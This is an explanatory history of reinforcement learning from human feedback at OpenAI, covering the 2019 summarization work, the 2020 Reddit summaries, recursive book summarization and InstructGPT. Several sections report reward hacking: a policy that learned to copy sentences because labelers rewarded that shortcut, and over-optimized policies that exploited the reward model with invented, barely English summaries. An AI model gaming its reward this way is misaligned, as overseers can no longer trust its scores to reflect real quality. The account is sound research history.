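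OpenAI concluded that the labelers wanted to work fast and had found a shortcut: "if the summary copies, then select it." Confirming that a sentence appears in the article is quicker than checking a paraphrase, which requires understanding the article. The reward model learned this preference, and the policy learned to copy. The training had not failed technically, and the final evaluation could not reveal the problem because it used the same pool of labelers with the same instructions. Because the labelers had in effect graded the model on their shortcut, its score of 96% against human writers was a warning.

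The model showed some evidence of skill in choosing what to copy. It opened with the first three words of the post in 28% of its Reddit summaries, but in only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". But GPT-2 without the feedback training didn't copy those openings either, so the model may not have learned to skip them from the feedback.

The labelers may also have been partly right about the news articles. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues repeated the comparison on CNN/Daily Mail with labelers they had trained closely, who again preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. The researchers checked the judgments by hand and generally agreed. But simple copying did poorly in their evaluations on Reddit posts. They had filtered the posts and used shorter summaries, so the two studies don't match exactly, but copying probably did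 more damage on Reddit than on news.

### How often people agreed

The 2019 team measured label quality only after the experiments. Two of the researchers answered 100 queries that five labelers had each already answered. The table shows how often two people picked the same output out of four. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

| Pair | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
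| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the table in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the table lists these as the agreement between pairs of labelers, so they were probably copied from the wrong row.

For Reddit, the table shows that labelers agreed with one another 8 points more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use. The margins of error are 2 and 5 points, so this gap is weak evidence at best. All 100 queries also showed outputs of untrained GPT-2, which seldom copied, so the figures are a poor guide to agreement later in training, when copying was common.

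Even the researchers disagreed about which summary was better in about four cases out of ten. One summary might leave out an important point while another gets a name wrong, and a labeler choosing between them has to decide which fault is worse. Such disagreements make it hard to tell a careless labeler from a careful one with different priorities. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it, since people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

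### Labeling while the model trains

The online system that produced the summaries worked as follows:

1. Labelers judge an initial set of outputs from untrained GPT-2, and the reward model trains on their choices.
2. PPO starts to adjust the policy, which makes 2 million attempts in all. Before each attempt, a formula determines how many labels the system should have by then.
3. The system sends the policy's recent outputs to Scale AI, and keeps at least 1,000 queries waiting there so that labelers never run out of work.
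4. If the labels fall behind schedule, training pauses until enough of them arrive.
5. At 19 evenly spaced label counts, the system refits the reward model. It starts again from the original GPT-2 with a new last layer and goes once through all the labels collected so far.

The formula in step 2 is

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where n is the number of the attempt, N₀ the number of initial labels and N the total. It puts most of the labeling early. A tenth of the way through training, the system should have 19% of the labels that follow the initial set, and by the halfway point 75%. The refits are therefore also more frequent at the start. With 60,000 labels in total, the reward model never had to wait for more than about 3,000 new ones.

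Some queries mixed two outputs from the current policy with two from the original GPT-2, so the team could track how often labelers preferred the policy's outputs. According to OpenAI, a label typically arrived about 30 minutes after the model wrote the text.

Whether collecting labels during training was worth the effort is less clear than the paper suggests. In its results table, the online model beat an offline model trained on the same number of labels, 60,000, in 64% of comparisons on Reddit and 65% on news. (The introduction gives 71% for Reddit without explaining the difference.) But on Reddit, the online model trained on 30,000 labels also beat the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%. More labels should not make a model worse, so chance differences between training runs can evidently produce gaps almost as large as the one between online and offline. Ziegler and colleagues do report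 that the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate, which is some further evidence for live labeling.

The team complained that the online system slowed software development because labeling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Machine-learning problems were also hard to track down because the researchers couldn't change one part and test it alone. They often had to switch to offline training to find a fault, then switch back.

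The third complaint, about quality control, is the most relevant to the copying. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which its trusted labelers agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The test questions showed outputs of untrained GPT-2, and the policy's outputs looked less and less like these as it changed, so a labeler could tell the two apart. By the time the company identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished, and they blamed these difficulties for their failure to catch the copying shortcut. The offline labels were also affected, because the team had collected them under the same demand for speed.

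The researchers planned to collect labels in batches in future work, keeping the reward model frozen while the policy trained. Labelers could then spend longer on each batch, and the researchers could check the labels before using them. Li and colleagues had recommended a similar method for their film bot three years earlier, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted batched collection for their Reddit summaries in 2020.

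Ziegler and colleagues believed that poor data mainly limited their results, but better labels might not have been enough with this base model. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 wrote an accurate summary only about one time in five. If the four summaries in a query were independent, about 41% of queries would contain no accurate summary. The accurate ones would often be copies, since the model was accurate when it copied. A careful labeler who cared mainly about truth would often have made the same choice as a hasty one looking for copied sentences. Supervised fine-tuning produced more original summaries, but only 8 of 30 were accurate on Reddit. Labelers could reward summaries that were both original and true only if the model wrote them reasonably often.

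### The flipped sign

In another run, someone on the team introduced a bug while reorganizing the code. It reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what the labelers liked least. Reversing the reward would usually produce gibberish, presumably because it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for departing from normal English. But this bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, which would cancel that effect, so the model continued to write fluently.

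The task was to continue a passage in a happy tone, and the instructions asked labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeler who saw something badly wrong should be able to stop the training run, as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

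## Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the copying in their summaries mainly on poor labels. On 2 September 2020 a team that included six of the eight 2019 authors published a second attempt. Stiennon and colleagues kept the task of summarizing Reddit posts but changed most of the conditions:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the policy | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
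| Starting point of the main models | GPT-2 | GPT-3-style model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries |
| Collection | Online | Batched |
| Choice in each query | Best of four | Better of two |
| Value function | Shared a network with the policy | Had its own network |
| Length of summaries | Up to 75 tokens | Up to 48 tokens |
| Labelers | Freelancers managed by Scale AI | About 80 contractors managed by OpenAI |

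The examples for supervised fine-tuning came from Reddit users, who often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The team kept 123,169 of about 3 million such posts, choosing forums that general readers can follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The base models learned to imitate these summaries, and the policy and the reward model both started as copies of the fine-tuned models.

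Stiennon and colleagues single out one change to the algorithm, a separate value network. The value function, which supplies PPO's expected reward, needs large corrections early in training. When it shares a network with the policy, those corrections also alter parameters the policy uses to write English, and can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining. Giving the value function its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model, led to clearly higher rewards but required more memory.

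Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models, on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, and admit that they had no systematic plan for which summaries to label next. Adding up the sources they list shows that only about 23% of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the rest involved only supervised models and human writers. Labeling the policy's latest outputs seems to have mattered less here than it had for the Pong agents of 2017.

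### Training and checking the labelers

OpenAI reported that in 2019 labelers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average. In 2020 the researchers first judged many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early labelers, then wrote instructions for the rest. The instructions rank the qualities of a good summary, with essence (how well it represents the post) first, then clarity, then accuracy.

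OpenAI hired its contractors through two labeling companies and the freelance site Upwork, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they made. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, OpenAI immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. It kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

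The team built its own labeling website, where a comparison went as follows:

1. The labeler reads the summaries without the post and writes down what they seem to mean.
2. The labeler reads the post.
3. The labeler marks on a nine-point scale which summary is better, and how confidently.

The first step reveals ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story would miss. It probably also made the 2019 shortcut less useful, since no one can learn what a summary means on its own by finding its sentences in the post.

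Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. They showed labelers the disputed cases, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes talked to labelers by video. They dismissed the lowest performers. To check whether standards shifted over the months, they included comparisons between summaries from a supervised model and human-written ones in most batches. The rate at which labelers preferred each kind stayed about the same.

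On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error are 2 and 4 points, so the labelers may not really have matched the researchers better than the researchers matched themselves. These rates look far higher than those of 2019, but with two options guessing already gives 50%, against 25% with four. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement each pair covered:

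| Pair | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 17% | 54% |

By this measure, summaries were about as hard to judge as before, but the labelers matched the researchers better. The correction is crude. The 2020 rates leave out cases where either person was indifferent, which raises the 2020 figures in both rows. Using the figure from the 2019 paper's main text changes the 17% to 28%, which would still leave a large improvement.

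Other results make the benefit of careful labeling less clear. In the training data, a majority vote of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeler, but the team usually bought one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Removing the less confident answers made the reward model worse, and leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement didn't help. The reward model could evidently tolerate a good deal of random error, as opposed to the error that labelers shared in 2019.

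The training taught the labelers to judge summaries by the researchers' standards. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They thought this was reasonable for summaries, but not for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

### Preference over the authors' own summaries

Labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by the posts' authors, so a 50% win rate means a model matched the authors. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. Feedback therefore improved quality more than a tenfold increase in size did. Size still helped, as the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70%.

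Part of that lead came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries close to the maximum length. To correct for this, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner of a comparison from which systems wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting the length term to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the larger model's score fell from 70% to 65%, and length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

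Labelers also rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The larger feedback model's summaries received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model's and 23% for Reddit users' own summaries. The biggest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary includes. But Reddit users wrote their summaries quickly, which set a low standard, and OpenAI said its models had probably not reached human level. As in 2019, the judges were the project's own labelers, but this time the researchers also checked the final evaluations and agreed with the labelers in 73% of cases.

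The models then summarized news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset without further training. The table gives the average ratings and lengths that Stiennon and colleagues reported for summaries by models with 6.7 billion parameters and for the summaries supplied with the dataset.

| Summaries | Rating, 1 to 7 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
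| Feedback on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| Supervised on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written | 5.54 | 314 |

The feedback model was rated nearly as high as a model trained on news, with much shorter summaries. OpenAI also said that its summaries rated higher than human-written ones of equal length, but this depends on the length. Based on the paper's estimates of how much each group's rating rises per 100 extra characters, the human summaries are slightly ahead at 175 characters, and the model overtakes them at about 190. Its lead looks large at 300 characters, but it rarely wrote summaries that long. The human summaries are a poor standard here too. When the researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the article's opening sentences to the human summary, 13 of the human summaries had left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article, probably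 because news sites write them as highlights to go with a headline.

### How far the reward model could be trusted

The reward model had learned to detect changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, while other people preferred that version 84% of the time. But the model had also learned the labelers' preference for longer summaries and exaggerated it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

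People who post on the Reddit forum r/tifu tell stories of their embarrassing mistakes and aren't asking for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of these posts, the smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about two times in three, presumably because so many of the other posts do ask for advice. The larger model preferred the original three times in four.

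Training will push a policy toward such errors. To trace over-optimization, the team trained policies against the third of its four generations of reward models. Halving the penalty constant β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model, which rose from 3.8 to 19. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 19 means that the policy makes each token about 1.5 times as probable as the supervised model does, on average. The most extreme policy with published samples reached a divergence of 250, which makes each token about 180 times as probable.

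OpenAI found that people's preference for the policies' summaries peaked when the reward model scored them about as high as the top 1% of human-written ones. Beyond that point, the reward model was scoring summaries higher than nearly anything a person had written, and it had been trained on few examples of that kind. One over-optimized policy summarized a post by a man wondering whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. Its summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in swearing. It contains a lot of detail, much of it invented, and hardly reads as English.

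The older automatic measure, ROUGE, did worse, agreeing with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models and only about 50%, no better than guessing, on summaries from the feedback model. The team also used each measure to pick the best of N summaries from the supervised model, a method called best-of-N. Quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward models.

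In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N summaries and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest, so no reinforcement learning is needed. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, labelers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality. This suggests that most of the gain came from having a good reward model rather than from the method that used it. The practical argument for PPO is that it needs extra computation only once, during training, while best-of-512 has to write 512 summaries for every one it delivers.

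### Three times the labels or twice the size

Training the larger policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, compared with one day on a single graphics card for an Atari agent in 2017. Labeling took thousands of hours. The released dataset has 64,832 comparisons, so even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of Atari clips.

With both computing and labor this expensive, it matters which of them buys more. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and measured how often each predicted the labelers' choices on new examples. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8. As a formula,

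gain in points ≈ 1.1 · log₂(ratio of labels) + 1.8 · log₂(ratio of sizes)

Doubling the reward model's size added about 1.8 points and doubling the number of labels added about 1.1, so doubling the size helped about as much as tripling the labels (2^(1.8/1.1) ≈ 3). A laboratory with 20,000 comparisons could therefore gain about as much by doubling the size of its reward model as by collecting 40,000 more comparisons. Across the whole experiment, increasing the labels eightfold added about 3.3 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest added about 11.

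This is good evidence that larger pretrained models made each label more useful, but the exchange rate between model size and labels can't be extrapolated far. By the formula, going from the 774 million parameters of 2019 to 6.7 billion adds 5.6 points of accuracy. Matching that with labels alone would take 34 times as many, or about 2 million, and nobody tested anything near that number. The gains also have to shrink as accuracy approaches the limit set by the labelers' own disagreements, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already getting close to the accuracy of a single person. A label is paid for once, whereas a larger model costs more every time it runs, and in these experiments the policy and value function were as large as the reward model.

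Accuracy here also means how well the reward model predicts labelers' preferences, whatever those are. With the 2019 labels, a larger reward model might only have learned those labelers' preference for copied sentences more precisely.

Hugging Face reproduced the Reddit work in 2024 on Pythia, a family of openly available models, and showed how PPO's results scale across several model sizes. Outsiders could repeat the experiment without hiring labelers because OpenAI had released its human comparisons of summaries.

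### What stopped the copying

The summaries of 2020 no longer consisted mostly of copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying differently from the 2019 team, as the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also occur in the post in the same order. Some overlap is unavoidable. The share was 53% for the smaller feedback model and 46% for the larger one, compared with about 49% for the supervised models, so feedback changed the amount of copying little.

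Supervised training alone does not explain this. The 2019 model fine-tuned before feedback also copied little, but its summaries were often inaccurate, and labelers preferred those of the copying model by 80% to 20%. Supervised training had kept the model from copying even though the labels still favored it. So the new labels must have changed something, or the model must have become much better at paraphrasing, and there is evidence for both.

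The best evidence for the role of the labels comes from judgments of texts that no model wrote. The 2019 labelers nearly always preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's summary, while the 2020 labelers rated such copying poorly. Of the reward models trained on the new labels, the smaller scored the author's summary higher in 63% of cases and the larger in 56%. A stronger policy can't explain why the labelers' judgments changed, because Reddit users wrote the sentences being judged. Part of the change may come from the filtering of the dataset, which removed very short and often bad summaries, and from the new length limit, which left less room for copying.

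The effect of scale is harder to assess. At 1.3 billion parameters, the smaller model was only 1.7 times the size of the 2019 one, for which the scaling formula predicts a gain of about 1.3 points in reward-model accuracy. About the first 10,800 comparisons involved a policy of 750 million parameters, slightly smaller than the GPT-2 of 2019. But parameter counts may understate the difference, because the new base models had trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, while the 2019 model had trained only on WebText, the web pages collected for GPT-2. Size also affected copying. Feedback raised the overlap from 49% to 53% in the smaller model but lowered it from 49% to 46% in the larger one, and the news articles show the same pattern. A more capable model may be able to stay accurate while copying less.

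The supervised start probably stopped the wholesale copying, and better labeling kept the reward model from bringing it back. The larger base model then probably made original summaries accurate enough for careful labelers to prefer them. That order of causes is a judgment, because no experiment changed one condition at a time. The effect of batched collection is the least certain, because the team never ran an online version with the new labelers for comparison.

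Four peer reviewers assessed *Learning to summarize with human feedback* for NeurIPS 2020, which published their reports. One asked whether the team had tested its preference for collecting feedback in batches rather than online. Another wanted a direct comparison with the 2019 system, which would have helped answer that question. This second reviewer also wrote that a "high-touch relationship with labelers" could not be a good contribution, and raised the paper's score from 2 to 6 after the authors replied.

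The reviewers largely agreed that the method wasn't new. One found "very little novelty in the sense of machine learning". A second wrote that the team had made minor changes to the 2019 approach and scaled it up, but thought the results important enough to publish. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its strong results and its dataset, while noting "little technical novelty". The reviewers were experts with good reason to look for new ideas, so their opinions are strong evidence that a lack of ideas hadn't held the method back since 2019. Much of the improvement was in management, which a machine-learning conference has no obvious way to reward.

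### Judging a book

OpenAI spent thousands of hours collecting human judgments but did not test whether the same hours would have been better spent paying people to write excellent summaries for the model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues called this test prohibitively expensive. Their supervised models had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users wrote, which made the comparison with the feedback-trained models somewhat unfair.

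Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the test on passages from books in a follow-up at OpenAI, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Many of their labelers both wrote summaries and compared them. Writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, including reading the passage, while a comparison took about 1.8 minutes because labelers judged three pairs for each passage they read. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. At the measured speeds, the mixed data would take roughly 1,400 hours to produce and the written summaries alone 2,200. Once a model has learned the basics from written summaries, further hours are better spent on judging its output than on writing more.

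That calculation assumes that people can judge quickly, which they can't do with a summary of a novel. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary. The labor that produced the project's roughly 100,000 examples and comparisons on short texts would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

Wu and colleagues avoided the reading by dividing the work, much as Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018:

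1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarizes each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

At each stage, labelers read only the short text given to the model and judged the summary by that text alone. This made each task more than 50 times faster than reading and summarizing a whole book. The same model handled every stage, and training it on only the opening section of each book worked about as well as training it on all the sections.

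To test the results, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads and paid two people to read each one. The readers gave 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the summaries by the best model, which had 175 billion parameters. Human-written summaries also sometimes got that score. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better, a higher rate than for Reddit posts. People who had read the book could judge a summary well enough, but getting them to read it was expensive.

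Dividing the work avoided that expense but also hid some errors from the labelers. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler who read only the same few hundred words would have had little reason to object.

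## InstructGPT, 2021 to early 2022

The labelers of 2020 worked only on summaries, a task for which researchers could write down what they meant by a good result. With InstructGPT, OpenAI tried to make the same method work for almost any written request to a language model. The formulas needed little change, but the team needed a large and varied sample of requests, most of which came from the customers of a product.

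GPT-3, a family of language models with up to 175 billion parameters, made the product possible. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that GPT-3 could do a wide range of tasks when given instructions in words or a few examples, whereas earlier models needed further training on thousands of examples. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. Because users could specify a task in the prompt, one model could serve many customers with different needs.

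In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced a private beta of its API, which let other companies' software send text to GPT‑3 and get a continuation back. OpenAI already offered customers the option of improving results on their task with feedback from users or labelers, three months before the paper on Reddit summaries appeared. By September, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of requests for access. In March 2021, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that more than 300 applications used the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

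### Collecting instructions

GPT-3 was bad at following plain instructions because it had learned to continue text. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it how to steal from a grocery store, it added more questions of the same kind, including how to get away with murder. When they asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. Customers got around this by writing prompts that the answer would naturally continue, such as a list of baby names with the first two filled in. As a result, few of them sent instructions, and the team could not collect many until it had a model that followed them. It broke the circle as follows:

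1. Labelers made up prompts themselves. Some described any task that came to mind, some gave an instruction with several worked examples, and some followed the uses that people had described when applying for access to the API.
2. Labelers wrote answers to these prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. It put the resulting model on the API as a beta in January 2021.
3. Customers tried the beta model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. A notice told them that OpenAI might use their prompts for training.
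4. Labelers wrote and ranked answers to the customers' prompts, and the team used this data to train the models in the paper.

The team left out prompts from customers' finished applications because consent was easier to get in the Playground. It also removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organization. The training data came to:

| Purpose | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
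|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers for supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The PPO prompts needed no human labels. Each customer contributed six prompts on average, so about 5,200 customers took part. The labelers wrote less than the first row suggests, because the team often made several prompts from one instruction by combining it with different sets of worked examples.

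Customers wanted help with a wide range of tasks. Labelers classified 46% of the prompts used for the reward model as requests to generate text, 12% as open questions and 11% as brainstorming. Summarization, which OpenAI's researchers had worked on for two years, made up only 4%.

Without an API, a laboratory could have paid labelers to write more prompts, as OpenAI did at the start. But the labelers would have had to guess what people wanted, and keep guessing as the model improved and people found new uses for it.

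In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for the API and named the instruct models among the past year's improvements. The models became the default on 27 January 2022, when OpenAI published *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which describes them as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. Ouyang and colleagues submitted their paper on 4 March. The API models were trained on the same human data by a slightly different method, so the paper's results may not apply exactly to the models customers used.

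OpenAI decided to sell access to a language model well before it had a version that reliably followed instructions. Selling access provided much of the data needed to apply RLHF to a wide range of tasks.

### Screening the labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Summaries of Reddit posts had rarely raised delicate questions, but customers' prompts could be about anything, and the team wanted labelers who would notice harmful or offensive text. It tested candidates in four ways:

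- They marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the team compared their answers with its own.
- They ranked several answers to customers' prompts, which the team again compared with its own rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed careful handling, and researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and used this question to get a range of backgrounds.

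The team looked for about 75% agreement in the first two tests and an average grade of 6 in the third, but used its judgment to make the final choice. It then trained and supervised the labelers much as in 2020.

Ouyang and colleagues report that these labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently did not make the labelers agree more, though the team used it mainly to find people sensitive to harm. Both rates are high for such varied tasks, and close to the 73% agreement between researchers on Reddit summaries.

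For each prompt, a labeler graded every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. During training, the team told labelers to put helpfulness first when the user's interests conflicted with other concerns. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead, because those were the qualities it ultimately cared about.

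### Learning from rankings

Ranking four to nine answers is quicker than judging every pair separately. The roughly 33,000 ranked prompts give between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers, minus the ties, which the team discarded.

These pairs are partly redundant, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking yields 36 pairs but at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5, bits of information. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and at most about 4.6 bits.

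Because the same answer appeared in as many as eight pairs, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The team instead processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses, which gave each prompt the same weight however many answers the labeler ranked. This method was also faster, since the reward model had to process each answer only once.

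The team trained all the policies, including the one with 175 billion parameters, against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could potentially have predicted the labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable. PPO would also have needed much more compute, because it uses a value function that the team built from the reward model. In early tests, 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally good policies.

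In a separate test, the team divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups, about the rate at which two labelers agreed with each other, and 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out. A fairly small network could apparently judge answers about as well as these labelers, even when a much larger network had written them.

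Most of the ranked answers came from supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. This was batched collection, as in 2020.

### Mixing in the original training data

During PPO, each model wrote about 256,000 responses, or roughly eight per prompt. The training made the models better at customers' tasks but worse at some standard language tests. This kind of loss is known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high alignment tax would lead people to choose more capable models that had not been trained to do what users want.

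Their remedy was the γ term in the objective, with γ set to 27.8. For every PPO attempt, the policy also trained on eight pieces of text from GPT-3's original corpus, which doubled the training time. The table shows some results for 175-billion-parameter models given no worked examples in the prompt; higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO only | PPO with original text |
|---|---|---|---|
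| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest continuation | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0: answer questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: answer questions that need reasoning over a passage | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translate French into English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The phrase "minimal performance regressions" in the paper's abstract is generous for DROP, where the extra text recovered only about 15% of the loss. With worked examples in the prompt, it recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP and all of it on SQuAD. Part of the loss may be due to style. Both benchmarks measure how closely the words of an answer match a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points.

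The team also tried a stronger KL penalty, but even at 100 times its usual strength, it did not restore the lost performance, and it greatly reduced the reward. The penalty probably failed to restore performance because it applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, while the original corpus covers much more of what GPT-3 had learned.

### Results on customers' prompts

The main test used prompts from customers whose data had not been part of the training. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model had also started as a pretrained GPT-3 model, so this result does not show that pretraining mattered little.

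These prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were not significantly different. The labelers hired without screening, who had produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT by a similar margin. This was a useful check, because in the 2019 work on summaries the same pool of labelers had both trained and graded the model. But it was limited, because the new labelers came from the same companies and received instructions from the same researchers.

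InstructGPT also made up fewer facts. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarizing an article, it added information not in that text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In one published sample, the prompt contained a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list. GPT-3 wrote only the next step of the recipe, an instruction to bake the dish. InstructGPT began with the same step and then wrote a well-organized shopping list, but it still made up most of the quantities.

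The evidence on truthfulness in general is weaker. In the March 2022 version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They changed "about twice as often" to "more often" in the version published at NeurIPS later that year. In both versions, they described the improvement in human evaluations as small but significant, and thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring exaggerated the gains.

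### Prompting, imitation and comparisons

GPT-3 with a good prompt, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3 after PPO were each better than the one before, according to the labelers. It is harder to tell how much each step contributed. One way is to convert the win rates into differences on the reward scale. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate p corresponds to a gap of log(p/(1 − p)) points:

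| InstructGPT compared with | Win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 1.0 |

By this measure, a good prompt alone closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the team used Almeida's because it earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Customers could therefore have gotten about half of the improvement from GPT-3 itself, but each would have had to find a good prompt.

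Supervised fine-tuning closed a little less than half the gap, and the rankings and PPO closed the rest. This division is approximate because the figures put the supervised model slightly below GPT-3 with a good prompt, whereas Ouyang and colleagues rank it above, and the margins of error are wide enough for either to be true. Still, PPO seems to have added at least as much as supervised fine-tuning. Adding the original training text made little difference to the labelers' preferences.

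Results from the supervised models also suggest that accuracy in predicting labelers' wording is a limited measure of quality. After one pass through the example answers, the models started to get worse at predicting the wording of new ones. But people preferred models that had trained for longer, and the team settled on 16 passes.

OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with models trained on public datasets, which would have been cheaper than using labelers. Researchers elsewhere had built two large collections of training examples, FLAN and T0, by adding written instructions to existing datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering. OpenAI fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt but worse than the model trained on only 13,000 example answers from labelers. In direct comparisons,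 labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

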